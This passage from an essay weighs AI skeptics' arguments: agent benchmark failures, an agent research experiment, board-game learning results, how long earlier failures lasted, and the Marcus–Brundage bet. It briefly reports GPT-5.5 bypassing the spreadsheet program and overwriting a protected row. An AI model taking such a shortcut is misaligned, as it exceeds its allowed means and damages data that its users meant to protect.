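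Some failures came from the way agents see the screen. In a travel booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. A person closes it, but an agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do, and then clicks where the button used to be. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as easy for people if it takes them less than half an hour, and as easy for agents if five models average a partial score above 70%. Only 11.1% of the tasks easy for people were also easy for agents. Most of the tasks take people over an hour, though, so the 11.1% represents a few tasks at most.

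Agents also missed messages that arrived while they were working, and spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Sometimes they failed because they took a shortcut. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row.

Researchers could separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. If the agent can close the advertisement once it stops moving, the problem was speed. To test the effect of length, they could start the agent partway through a task, with the earlier work done correctly. To test novelty, they could replace a familiar program with an equally complicated one that has invented commands. People should try the new program too, because they would also need time to learn it.

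### Open-ended research

Most people could do the office work in *OSWorld 2.0* with some training, but very few could produce a publishable machine learning paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could produce one, using the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the training data of a model that works with tables.

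Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days through OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with $3,000 for its own computation and additional credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result. The scores were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents needed very little help with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

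The agents went wrong when those ideas didn't work right away. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could exist. Its reviewer called that "a huge leap". Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

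Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. A software bug wiped the agents' working memory 14 times in one run and five in the other, but both papers failed in much the same way. The researchers also gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Like the other agents, it made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. It managed its budget badly in a different way, using all of it in just over two days.

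Poor judgment therefore explains these failures better than a lack of ideas or resources, though some of the collaborators blame a lack of creativity. Poor judgment does less harm in mathematics, because a proof checker rejects a bad argument. In these projects, the agent had to decide whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. A researcher could test this explanation by telling the agent only when its evidence is too weak to justify giving up, not what to try next. If its papers improved a lot, judgment was the main problem, but if it still had nothing worth publishing, it probably lacked ideas too.

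Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions themselves. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon get out of control.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But METR (2026) published a researcher's note, updated in July, describing a similar problem outside research. Models' work often looks good at first and worse the more closely one examines it, whereas a first impression of a person's work is usually more informative.

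### Learning from repeated play

A new employee who handles expense claims badly in the first week usually improves. A language model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it can learn on the job only by rereading notes or earlier text. Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized it, and it consists mostly of cards with text, so poor vision shouldn't matter much.

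Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game 30 times and took notes, but did not improve. An expert human achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any of the models. Newer models outperformed those from a year earlier only because they started at a higher level.

Epoch AI interpreted this as evidence that models remain limited by what they have trained on. But the models evidently also had trouble carrying out a good strategy, as well as finding one, since they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. A later guide with more specific steps helped more, so part of the difficulty was turning general advice into moves.

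The results changed within months. Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing a model that plays ten times with one that plays only twice and has to score well immediately. At first, the difference was about zero or negative. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice and other leading models were gaining two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

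Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a list of one researcher's reports, notes that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts at a game by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card. Playing it had been legitimate, and the best human player had done the same, so this wasn't really cheating. But a model that finds one powerful trick hasn't necessarily learned to play the rest of the game well.

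Thirteen people also completed the test, playing up to ten games each. Epoch AI says that the best models now score higher on average than the median person and occasionally match the top human score. This doesn't show that models learn as fast as people, because the models may start at a higher level. Epoch AI also measures human learning differently, by comparing a person's last two games with their first two. However, ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline to carry out a solution on ARC-AGI-3's much smaller games.

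How a model manages its memory can matter as much as practice. When the text of a long run gets too large, the software replaces older parts with a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, a difference of nearly three objectives, when the software did this earlier. An outside audit also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. A low score may therefore result from bad notes rather than an inability to learn the game.

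Other tests find more improvement. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives agents 134 tasks in areas such as science and software and lets them work for 12 hours with feedback. The average score after $t$ hours closely follows

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the level at which the score stops rising, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ determines how steep the rise is. For Opus 4.8, the fitted curve goes from about 30% after one hour to 51% after twelve, and levels off at 55%. On tasks with recorded human effort, experts spent an average of 57 hours, ByteDance Seed (2026) reports.

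A rising score doesn't prove that an agent has learned a skill, since anyone who keeps working on a task should make progress. A better test would give the agent a second task that needs the same skill, and compare its performance with that of an agent that hasn't practiced. Putting many unrelated tasks between the two would show whether the skill lasts. If people did the same sequence, researchers could also count how many examples people and agents needed. To test whether novelty is the obstacle, researchers could compare an agent's performance on an obscure game and on a famous one with similar rules.

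### What uneven ability supports

AI tends to be good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy, an observation often called Moravec's paradox. For example, a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still fail to file an expense claim. An Epoch AI employee found it easier to write an article than to build an interactive economic model, but expected AI to take longer to master writing the article.

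This unevenness supports part of the skeptics' description. We would expect a person who can do research mathematics to manage an expense claim, but, as with Chollet's chess example, we can't expect the same of a machine. High scores in mathematics and programming are therefore weak evidence that a model can do everything else an educated person can.

Step 3 is a claim about what happens as models scale, and unevenness at one moment can't establish it. Suppose a model's ability on task $i$ is

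$$a_i = g + d_i$$

where $g$ is its general level and $d_i$ is how far it is above or below that level on this task. If scaling raises $g$ and leaves every $d_i$ alone, the model stays exactly as uneven but fails fewer and fewer tasks. To support step 3, a skeptic needs a task on which $a_i$ hardly rises as models scale. Base models' scores on the original ARC puzzles were close to that, which is why they are good evidence about pretraining.

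The best reported rate of full completion on OSWorld 2.0 has roughly doubled since June, and models have begun to learn from repeated play. It's unclear whether scaling produced these gains, because developers also changed the training and the harness. But the gains make it hard to argue that models can't overcome these weaknesses. Open-ended research is a better example for skeptics, mainly because nobody has repeated the experiment on newer models.

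## From a missing ability to a long timeline

Even if today's agents lack the judgment for open-ended research and no amount of scaling will give it to them, general intelligence could still be close, because someone may soon find what is missing. The argument for a long timeline also needs a premise about how long that search will take. Skeptics have written a great deal about the first three steps of their argument and very little about this premise.

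Evidence about what models can't do bears only indirectly on the premise. A failure may show that an idea is missing, but not whether the idea is hard to find or whether someone has already published it.

### Reasons to expect a long search

People who infer a long timeline from a missing ability usually point to how long earlier advances took. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that research can take "five, ten, twenty, thirty years" to change an industry, as deep learning did. Researchers had backpropagation in the 1980s, but neural networks didn't take over image recognition until 2012. LeCun's own work on learning from video has also been slow. In March 2024 he told Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that his group had worked on it for ten years and had made significant progress only in the last two or three.

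Several ideas may also be missing. LeCun told Fridman that researchers still had to work out how a machine can learn a world model by observation, plan with that model, and plan at several levels of detail. Engineers could build two levels by hand, with one program choosing a robot dog's path to the kitchen and another moving its legs. But nobody had shown a system that learned such levels for itself, and LeCun said "we really have absolutely no idea how to do this".

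The number of missing ideas makes a large difference. Suppose each one takes ten years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery every year. If three ideas have to come one after another, the average wait is 30 years. If researchers can look for all three at once, the average wait for the last one is

$$10\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 18 \text{ years}$$

LeCun, though, considers reaching the intelligence of a dog harder than getting from there to a human level, according to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). If he is right, most of the wait comes before AI reaches a dog's level, and the rest could follow quickly.

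Chollet and LeCun also complain that nearly everyone is working on the same approach. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed the company for ending open publication of frontier research and for starting a wave of enthusiasm for language models that left little room for anything else. In 2015 or 2016, he said, a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun told an audience that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested is counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS".

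This concentration probably does slow work on alternatives, compared with spreading the same money more evenly. But by Chollet's own figure, even 1% of today's researchers working on something else would outnumber the entire field of 2015 ten to one. His other complaint, about secrecy, is also open to doubt. LeCun told Fridman that other groups reproduced AlphaGo within three months without detailed information, and that knowing something is possible is enough reason to try it. OpenAI, which Chollet accused of delaying the missing idea, had itself found at least part of it six months after his interview, when it produced o3, the system he credited with adapting to tasks it had never seen.

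### Reasons to expect a shorter one

Deep learning took decades to succeed partly because computers were too slow. According to The Decoder, Chollet attributes its breakthroughs in the 2010s largely to falling computing costs. A good idea published today could run immediately on existing data centers, unless it needs different hardware or far more computation. Once an idea works, companies adopt it fast. LeCun recalls that basically every speech system on mobile phones used deep learning within 18 months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition.

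The quick rise of language models from obscurity to dominance is evidence that a new method can improve very fast. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, and seven years later a successor wrote Olympiad proofs at gold-medal level. Few people in 2018 would have believed that a little-known method could get that far by 2025. A skeptic can fairly reply that language models still weren't generally intelligent by then, so their progress doesn't show that a method can go from a first paper to general intelligence in seven years.

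AI can also help with the search. LeCun expects AI systems to work like a staff of diligent research assistants, with people still choosing the problems. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found when they gave agents two research questions, since the agents handled nearly all the engineering but drew bad conclusions from it. If engineering takes up a share $f$ of research time and AI makes it $s$ times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

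$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f = 0.7$ and $s = 10$, the speedup is about 2.7, which would cut an 18-year search to about seven years. Even infinitely fast engineering would speed up the search by a factor of only 3.3, because people would still have to do the other 30%. Much of that 30% is judgment, so if judgment is the missing ability, AI will be least helpful with the part of the search that most needs help.

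The missing idea may also exist already. Marcus, Chollet and LeCun have each proposed something to replace or supplement pure language models. If one of them is right, researchers already have much of the idea and mainly need to make it work. That can still be slow, as LeCun's decade of work with video suggests. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that LeCun has indicated AMI Labs may not have a product for about five years. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public release is May 2028. It puts the chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028 at 15%.

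Reasonable assumptions about how many ideas are needed, how large the field is and how much AI will help give timelines from a few years to several decades. A skeptic can defend a long timeline within that range, but the failures of current models aren't evidence for the long end over the short one.

### The skeptics' own dates

Chollet's estimates have changed the most. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time until general intelligence from about ten years to about five, and in March 2026 he expected it in the early 2030s. But he did not change his mind about scaling. In the abstract for his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025).

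Chollet halved his timeline while still holding to step 3, so the timeline must have depended on something else, probably how hard he thought the missing part would be to build. He had told Patel in 2024 that scaling up a model's memory was easy, and that the architecture for deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". The first working version of that architecture arrived within months. Someone who fully agreed with his case against pretraining could therefore have expected general intelligence in 2030 or in 2060.

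His estimate hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he said five years, which meant 2030, and in 2026 he said the early 2030s. In between, scores on ARC-AGI-2, his second test, rose from almost nothing to 84.6%. He apparently didn't take this rapid progress as a reason to shorten his timeline again.

Marcus gives his timeline by ruling out years. In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that general intelligence would not arrive that year or in 2027. By the middle of 2026, he had ruled out the rest of the decade and said the field was "not even close" (Marcus 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*).

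The second forecast, though it sounds bleak, is compatible with Chollet's and with one from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put general intelligence five to ten years away, as Fortune (2026) reports. A few months later he said 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus, one of the best-known skeptics, pointed out the inconsistency and sided with the January forecast, which means 2031 to 2036.

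They had also agreed on a demanding definition. Hassabis requires a system to have every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He would also require physical skill. Hardly any individual meets that standard. A system could do most people's work and still fall short, so Marcus's timeline is long partly because his definition is so demanding.

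LeCun's dates are the hardest to follow. In The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*, he also complains that models trained on vast amounts of text still don't grasp that equality works in both directions. He probably said this after the reversal curse became known in September 2023, and he was still at Meta, which he left in November 2025, so he was ruling out AGI until some point between late 2028 and late 2030. At Davos he said that training language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, which is a claim about the method, not a date. He has also told Fridman that AGI will arrive gradually and is "not going to be an event", so there may be no single year to predict. These remarks set an earliest date but no latest one, so we can't tell from them whether his timeline has become shorter or longer.

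### How long the failures lasted

Another way to estimate how long a missing idea will take to find is to look at how long earlier failures lasted. In the table below, a failure starts in the month someone published the test or publicly described the problem, and ends with the first reported result of about 85% or better. Failures that are still open are counted up to October 2026.

| Failure | Start | End | Months |
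|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 (87.5%) | 61 |
| The five scenes in the Alexander–Vitor bet | June 2022 | June 2025 (all five) | 36 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 (84.6%) | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 (97.6%) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the Provider Adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 (99.9%) | 6 |
| Reversal curse under ordinary training | September 2023 | Open | 37 so far |
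| A home robot that can clear the dinner table | March 2024 | Open | 31 so far |

Some of these entries depend on how terms are defined. If the threshold were 90%, ARC-AGI-1 would have lasted longer and ARC-AGI-2 would have lasted 16 months. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on March 25, would still be open if only results from the standard harness counted, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with it. The reversal curse stays open because fine-tuning on facts in one order still produces it, even though reasoning and search help models get around it.

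The five repaired failures lasted about 26 months on average. That figure is biased downward because it leaves out the failures that have lasted longest without a repair. It would be like estimating how long people live from the ages of those who have already died in a group where many are still alive. If every failure had the same constant chance of repair each month, a better estimate would be

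$$\frac{\text{total months, including open cases}}{\text{number of repaired failures}} = \frac{196}{5} \approx 39 \text{ months}$$

Robotics makes the estimate much less certain because its start date is disputed. The table counts from the interview in which LeCun told Fridman that companies couldn't build a domestic robot, but in the same interview he said the robotics industry had been waiting to emerge for 10 or 20 years. Counting from 10 or 20 years before the interview can more than double the estimate, raising it to between 63 and 87 months.

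The same bias exaggerates the apparent acceleration. ARC's three versions lasted 61, 11 and 6 months, but a test published in March 2026 could appear among the repaired cases in October only if it had lasted seven months or less. To check for acceleration fairly, we would take all the tests published each year, including forgotten ones, calculate the share that models solved within 12 months, and compare that share across years.

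The 61 months for ARC-AGI-1 also include years when few people were trying to solve it. Mike Knoop, who funded the prize, told Patel that very few people in his network had heard of ARC. Chollet said that researchers take up a benchmark once it is already fairly tractable. Part of the delay was therefore due to neglect, which is poor evidence that the puzzles needed a distant breakthrough.

Knoop nevertheless expected ARC to take years more. He cited a statistician's saying, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes". In one simple version of this rule, a problem that has stood for $t$ years has a probability of $t/(t+x)$ of standing for at least $x$ more. ARC had stood for about 4.6 years in June 2024, so under this rule it had an even chance of lasting another 4.6, and there was only about a 10% chance that a model would succeed within six months, as o3 did. Knoop was talking about a prize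 with stricter conditions, though, which o3 could not have won because it wasn't open source. One surprise doesn't refute the rule, but it illustrates that a failure's age is weak evidence about how long it will continue.

The table is evidence against treating a low score on a well-defined test as a sign that models will keep failing for decades. It is much weaker evidence about home robots or research judgment. Programs can check the answers on four of the five repaired tests, so developers can easily run millions of attempts and train on the successes. A robot clearing dishes in a real kitchen can make only one attempt at a time and may break plates, and reviewers need days or weeks to judge a research project. Marcus expected home robots in 2026 to be "all demo and very little product", and a good demonstration in one kitchen wouldn't show that he was wrong.

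General intelligence also requires fixing every important failure, so its date depends on the one that lasts longest. Suppose ten separate failures remain, each with the same chance of being fixed in any given month and an average of 39 months to go. The average wait for the last fix would be about nine and a half years. A single advance could shorten the wait by ending several failures at once, or one stubborn problem, such as robotics, could make it much longer. A timeline of a decade or more is therefore possible even if individual failures tend to be short-lived, but a skeptic arguing for one has to say which failure will last that long and why.

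## Whether the skeptics' predictions could be tested, and how they did

People can fairly test a skeptic's prediction that AI will keep failing at something only if it specifies a task, a date, someone to judge the outcome, and a result that would count against the skeptic. Few of the best-known skeptical statements include all four.

### Slogans, doubts and dated forecasts

The claim that models do not understand cannot yet be tested, because nobody has agreed on what behavior would show understanding. A skeptic can therefore keep repeating it whatever models do.

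Marcus's claim about scaling is only a little easier to test. At the end of 2024, he wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI* that events appeared to have confirmed his 2022 forecast that pure scaling would "eventually start to run out". A critic replied in the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that scaling will run out at some point but clearly hasn't yet. Because the forecast gave no date and there is no agreed measure of progress, both can still believe they were right.

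Pinker's doubts have the same weakness. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker noted in 2023 that a chatbot couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models could stop making this mistake without improving exponentially, so the doubt can't be scored.

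A single success is enough to refute LeCun's claims that language models will never do something, as happened with his example of the object on a table, but the claims can never be confirmed, because a later model might still succeed.

Some forecasts were much clearer. In August 2022, LessWrong users made predictions in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. One gave a 65% chance that GPT-4 would fail to reverse short strings of English text, letter by letter. He later tried sentences of about 80 characters on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly ran on GPT-4, and judged his prediction wrong. Another user predicted that GPT-4 would get the middle digits wrong when multiplying five-digit numbers. It got 12345 × 13579 wrong when someone asked it to work step by step, but got it right when someone else split the work into three detailed prompts. The forecaster hadn't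 said how much help was allowed.

In 2023, Jessica Taylor published a prompt that asked for a sequence of 20 words with a certain pattern of repeated words. She said models might solve that exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail on something similar that is easy for people. Her prediction allowed for contamination, the usual complaint that models may have trained on published prompts. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked the forecast as false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

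Probabilities also make a forecast easier to judge. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Google's AI achieved a gold-level score in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given that result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so an onlooker should at least double the odds that Yudkowsky understood AI progress better. The result doesn't prove Christiano wrong, since he never called it impossible.

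The same reasoning reveals a problem with many forecasts that do have a date. In general,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result if the skeptic is right})}{P(\text{result if the skeptic is wrong})}$$

A prediction is a useful test only if the two sides expect different results. Someone who thinks general intelligence needs an undiscovered idea might have given a 99.9% chance that it would not arrive in 2025, and someone who expected it around 2030 might have given 97%. The skeptic was right, but the ratio of these probabilities is only 1.03, so the outcome is almost no evidence for the skeptic's view over the other.

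### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, comes closest to meeting all these conditions. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins otherwise. A panel of judges chosen by agreement will decide.

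If Brundage loses, he donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. If Marcus loses, he donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Let $p$ be the probability that AI manages eight tasks. Brundage gains on average only if

$$2{,}000\,p > 20{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus gains on average whenever his own chance of winning is above 9%. He would have had reason to accept even if he had expected to lose, so the odds tell us a lot about Brundage's confidence and very little about Marcus's. A note in the terms warns readers about this. Both men have also pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so they are really betting on who chooses the charity.

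Brundage's confidence is remarkable given how hard the tasks are. If all ten were equally hard and independent, AI would need about an 89% chance of managing each one to have a 91% chance of managing at least eight. But their difficulty varies. Marcus and Brundage describe four as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring expertise, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. Even if AI manages the six easier tasks, it needs two of the four hardest. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning the bet.

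The two men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They did not agree that a lower score would be evidence against it, and such a score would often be weak evidence. Hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, so a system could match most people at most things and Brundage could still lose the bet.

### The ten tasks in late 2026

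On September 2, six days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He has a stake in the answer. The table gives a provisional assessment as of early December.

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unclear |
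| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Probably close |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Success on small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear for ordinary software |
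| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no help | No clear success |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no help | No clear success |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no help | Disputed |
| Translate proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Probably close |

The entries marked "unclear" depend mostly on reliability. A model that writes a good obituary nine times out of ten but invents a job for the subject the tenth time has not done the task as Marcus means it. He still lists making things up among the main differences between machines and people. The task involving novels looks easier, and at the end of 2025 Taylor thought AI could perhaps already pass it.

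GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence about video games. But those games are turn-based, and agents that operate a computer have trouble even with a drifting advertisement, so they would probably fail at a fast commercial game.

Claude helped write the Lean version of the Riemann proof, far more than 10,000 lines of code that a computer accepts. This doesn't settle the programming task, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, while a bug in ordinary software can go unnoticed for months. The task also calls for working from a plain description or a conversation with a nonexpert, and Alpöge was an expert user.

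His months of guidance also make the Riemann proof a poor example of discovery with little or no human involvement. The Navier–Stokes proof fits that condition better, but mathematicians can't yet say whether it contains a new idea. On October 26, OpenAI claimed that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If that result holds up, it would fit the word "paradigm-shifting" better. The company announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem, on the same day but did not release its 1,147 pages, so outside judges couldn't count it.

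AI has advanced most clearly at translating written proofs into formal ones. But a valid formal proof doesn't necessarily match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. For the bet, an AI would have to translate all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, each relying only on results already in formal libraries or close to them. A system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would translate all 20 only 36% of the time.

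Marcus's "approximately zero" is defensible if a task counts only when AI does it reliably, but it understates how close AI is to doing some of the tasks. The terms help Brundage because a task only has to be technically feasible with about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. Marcus is still the favorite, because Brundage has about a year left and needs at least one success among books, screenplays and discoveries, along with all the other tasks.

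### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

Four of the ten tasks come from an older challenge. In 2022, Musk wrote that he would be surprised if general intelligence had not arrived by 2029, according to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. He and Ernest Davis had drawn up five tasks, of which AI would have to do three. The five were following films, understanding novels, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, translating mathematical proofs, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied as of June 3, according to Wadhwa and Marcus's *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong about* (2022).

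The bet that Musk ignored would have been much riskier for Marcus than the one Brundage accepted. Musk could have won without a robot, a prize-winning book or a great discovery, and he would have had two more years. The Metaculus forecasters who favored Marcus against Brundage also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the achievements Marcus proposed to Musk before 2030. By their estimates, Marcus would probably lose to Musk and beat Brundage, although most of the tasks in the Musk bet are also in the Brundage bet.

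Forecasters can disagree about the same task because they would judge success differently. Manifold's *In 2029 will any AI be able to take*, a market on the proof task, stood at 83% in May 2026. It resolves yes if an AI succeeds on 75% of the mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server in 2029. A system with a 75% chance of translating any given paper would get 20 out of 20 only about 0.3% of the time, though the papers in the Brundage bet should be easier.

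In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise it to $10 million, Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of*. On August 31, 2026, Musk said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million, and he says Musk did not respond to either offer. Because Musk never accepted, the two men never settled who would judge these forecasts or how.

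### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus also publishes predictions for each year and grades them himself. For 2024, he made seven:

- seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4
- no massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one
- price wars
- very little lasting advantage for any company
- no robust solution to models inventing facts
- modest lasting adoption by companies
- modest profits, split seven to ten ways

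Marcus judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3. A critic he had asked to assess the list gave him 3.25 out of 7. The critic wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better, which is a good way to expose a forecast that sounds right whatever happens. The critic also took the predicted range of "seven to ten" models at GPT-4's level literally, and marked it wrong after counting more than 20. Marcus replied that people had been surprised by how high his prediction was.

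But the method depends on how someone words the opposite of a prediction. As the opposite of "modest" adoption, the critic chose adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. He then scored the prediction as false because every company was trying to use AI. Marcus objected that trying a product is different from adopting it, and the list hadn't specified how to measure adoption.

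The most disputed prediction was Marcus's claim that 2024 would bring no massive advance, which he tied to the release of GPT-5. He deserves credit for predicting that GPT-5 would not appear that year, since in January a prediction market had put the chance of its release at 76%. But he was probably wrong about the broader claim, because an advance came under a different name. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and OpenAI's models went from 5% on ARC with GPT-4o to 87.5% with o3.

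Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence, and counted 16 of those 17 as correct. Anyone who makes 17 predictions that each have a 95% chance of coming true should expect to get about 16 right, so the score alone is not impressive. He predicted, for example, that invented facts and "reasoning flubs" would remain a problem for generative AI, that copyright lawsuits would continue, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. A person who expected general intelligence in 2030 could have agreed with nearly all of these predictions.

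Seven of the 17 clearly concern what AI can do. Nine are about profits, regulation, lawsuits, electricity, jobs, and how widely companies release or use their products. The last repeats three predictions he made an hour before OpenAI announced o3. The best prediction was that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. It was specific about the tasks, the number and the date, and Taylor independently judged it correct.

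Predictions about business should be scored separately, because a company's commercial success has little bearing on whether scaling leads to general intelligence. Marcus's record on investors is also worse. He admitted he was "flat out wrong" about them in 2024, when he doubted that OpenAI would get another large round of funding. He also conceded that he had overstated his forecast that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. One of his predictions for 2026 was that people would come to know 2025 as the year the bubble peaked, though valuations might rise before they fell. That qualification makes it hard to say when the prediction would have failed.

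### An audit of 2,218 claims

In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a user called davegoldblatt tried to check Marcus's whole newsletter. Claude and ChatGPT extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts and scored them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. The analysis found that Marcus was more right than wrong on claims the evidence could settle, and most accurate on specific technical faults. In a discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that the models scored 57% of 120 claims about invented facts as supported, but 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted.

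These figures are weak evidence about Marcus. No person checked the scores, and davegoldblatt acknowledged that the main set, which Claude produced, doesn't record the evidence behind each score. The ChatGPT scores relied on documents from AI companies, which rarely discuss their products' failures frankly. Readers who opened the data also found that many of the "supported" claims were trivial, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand," and enough claims like that can raise anyone's accuracy score.

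Scoring claims one at a time also doesn't account for how they support each other. Suppose a writer makes nine true observations about models' mistakes and concludes from them that the approach has hit a wall. He scores 90% even if the conclusion is false. According to davegoldblatt, the evidence went against Marcus most strongly on claims that deep learning was hitting a wall. Those claims matter most for step 3. A better audit would include only dated forecasts, have both sides agree on the wording before seeing the results, and weight each forecast by how much the two sides disagreed about it.

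### The forecast about compositional counterexamples

In July 2025, after conceding that Alexander had won his bet about five image prompts, Marcus made a forecast that does distinguish the two sides' views. He predicted that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find in late 2027 because of limits built into language models. He did not name a judge or define "easy".

Marcus said that in less than an hour he found half a dozen failures in GPT-4o that even a teenager would notice. If a critic can try one new prompt a minute, six failures in an hour means that the model gets about 10% of the critic's prompts wrong. Judges could repeat the exercise in December 2027 with a critic who wants the model to fail, count every attempt, and give the same prompts to a competent illustrator. If the critic found six failures, Marcus would be right that they are easy to find. To show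 that the limitation is inherent in language models, he would also need evidence that newer models had stopped improving.

### Claims and outcomes

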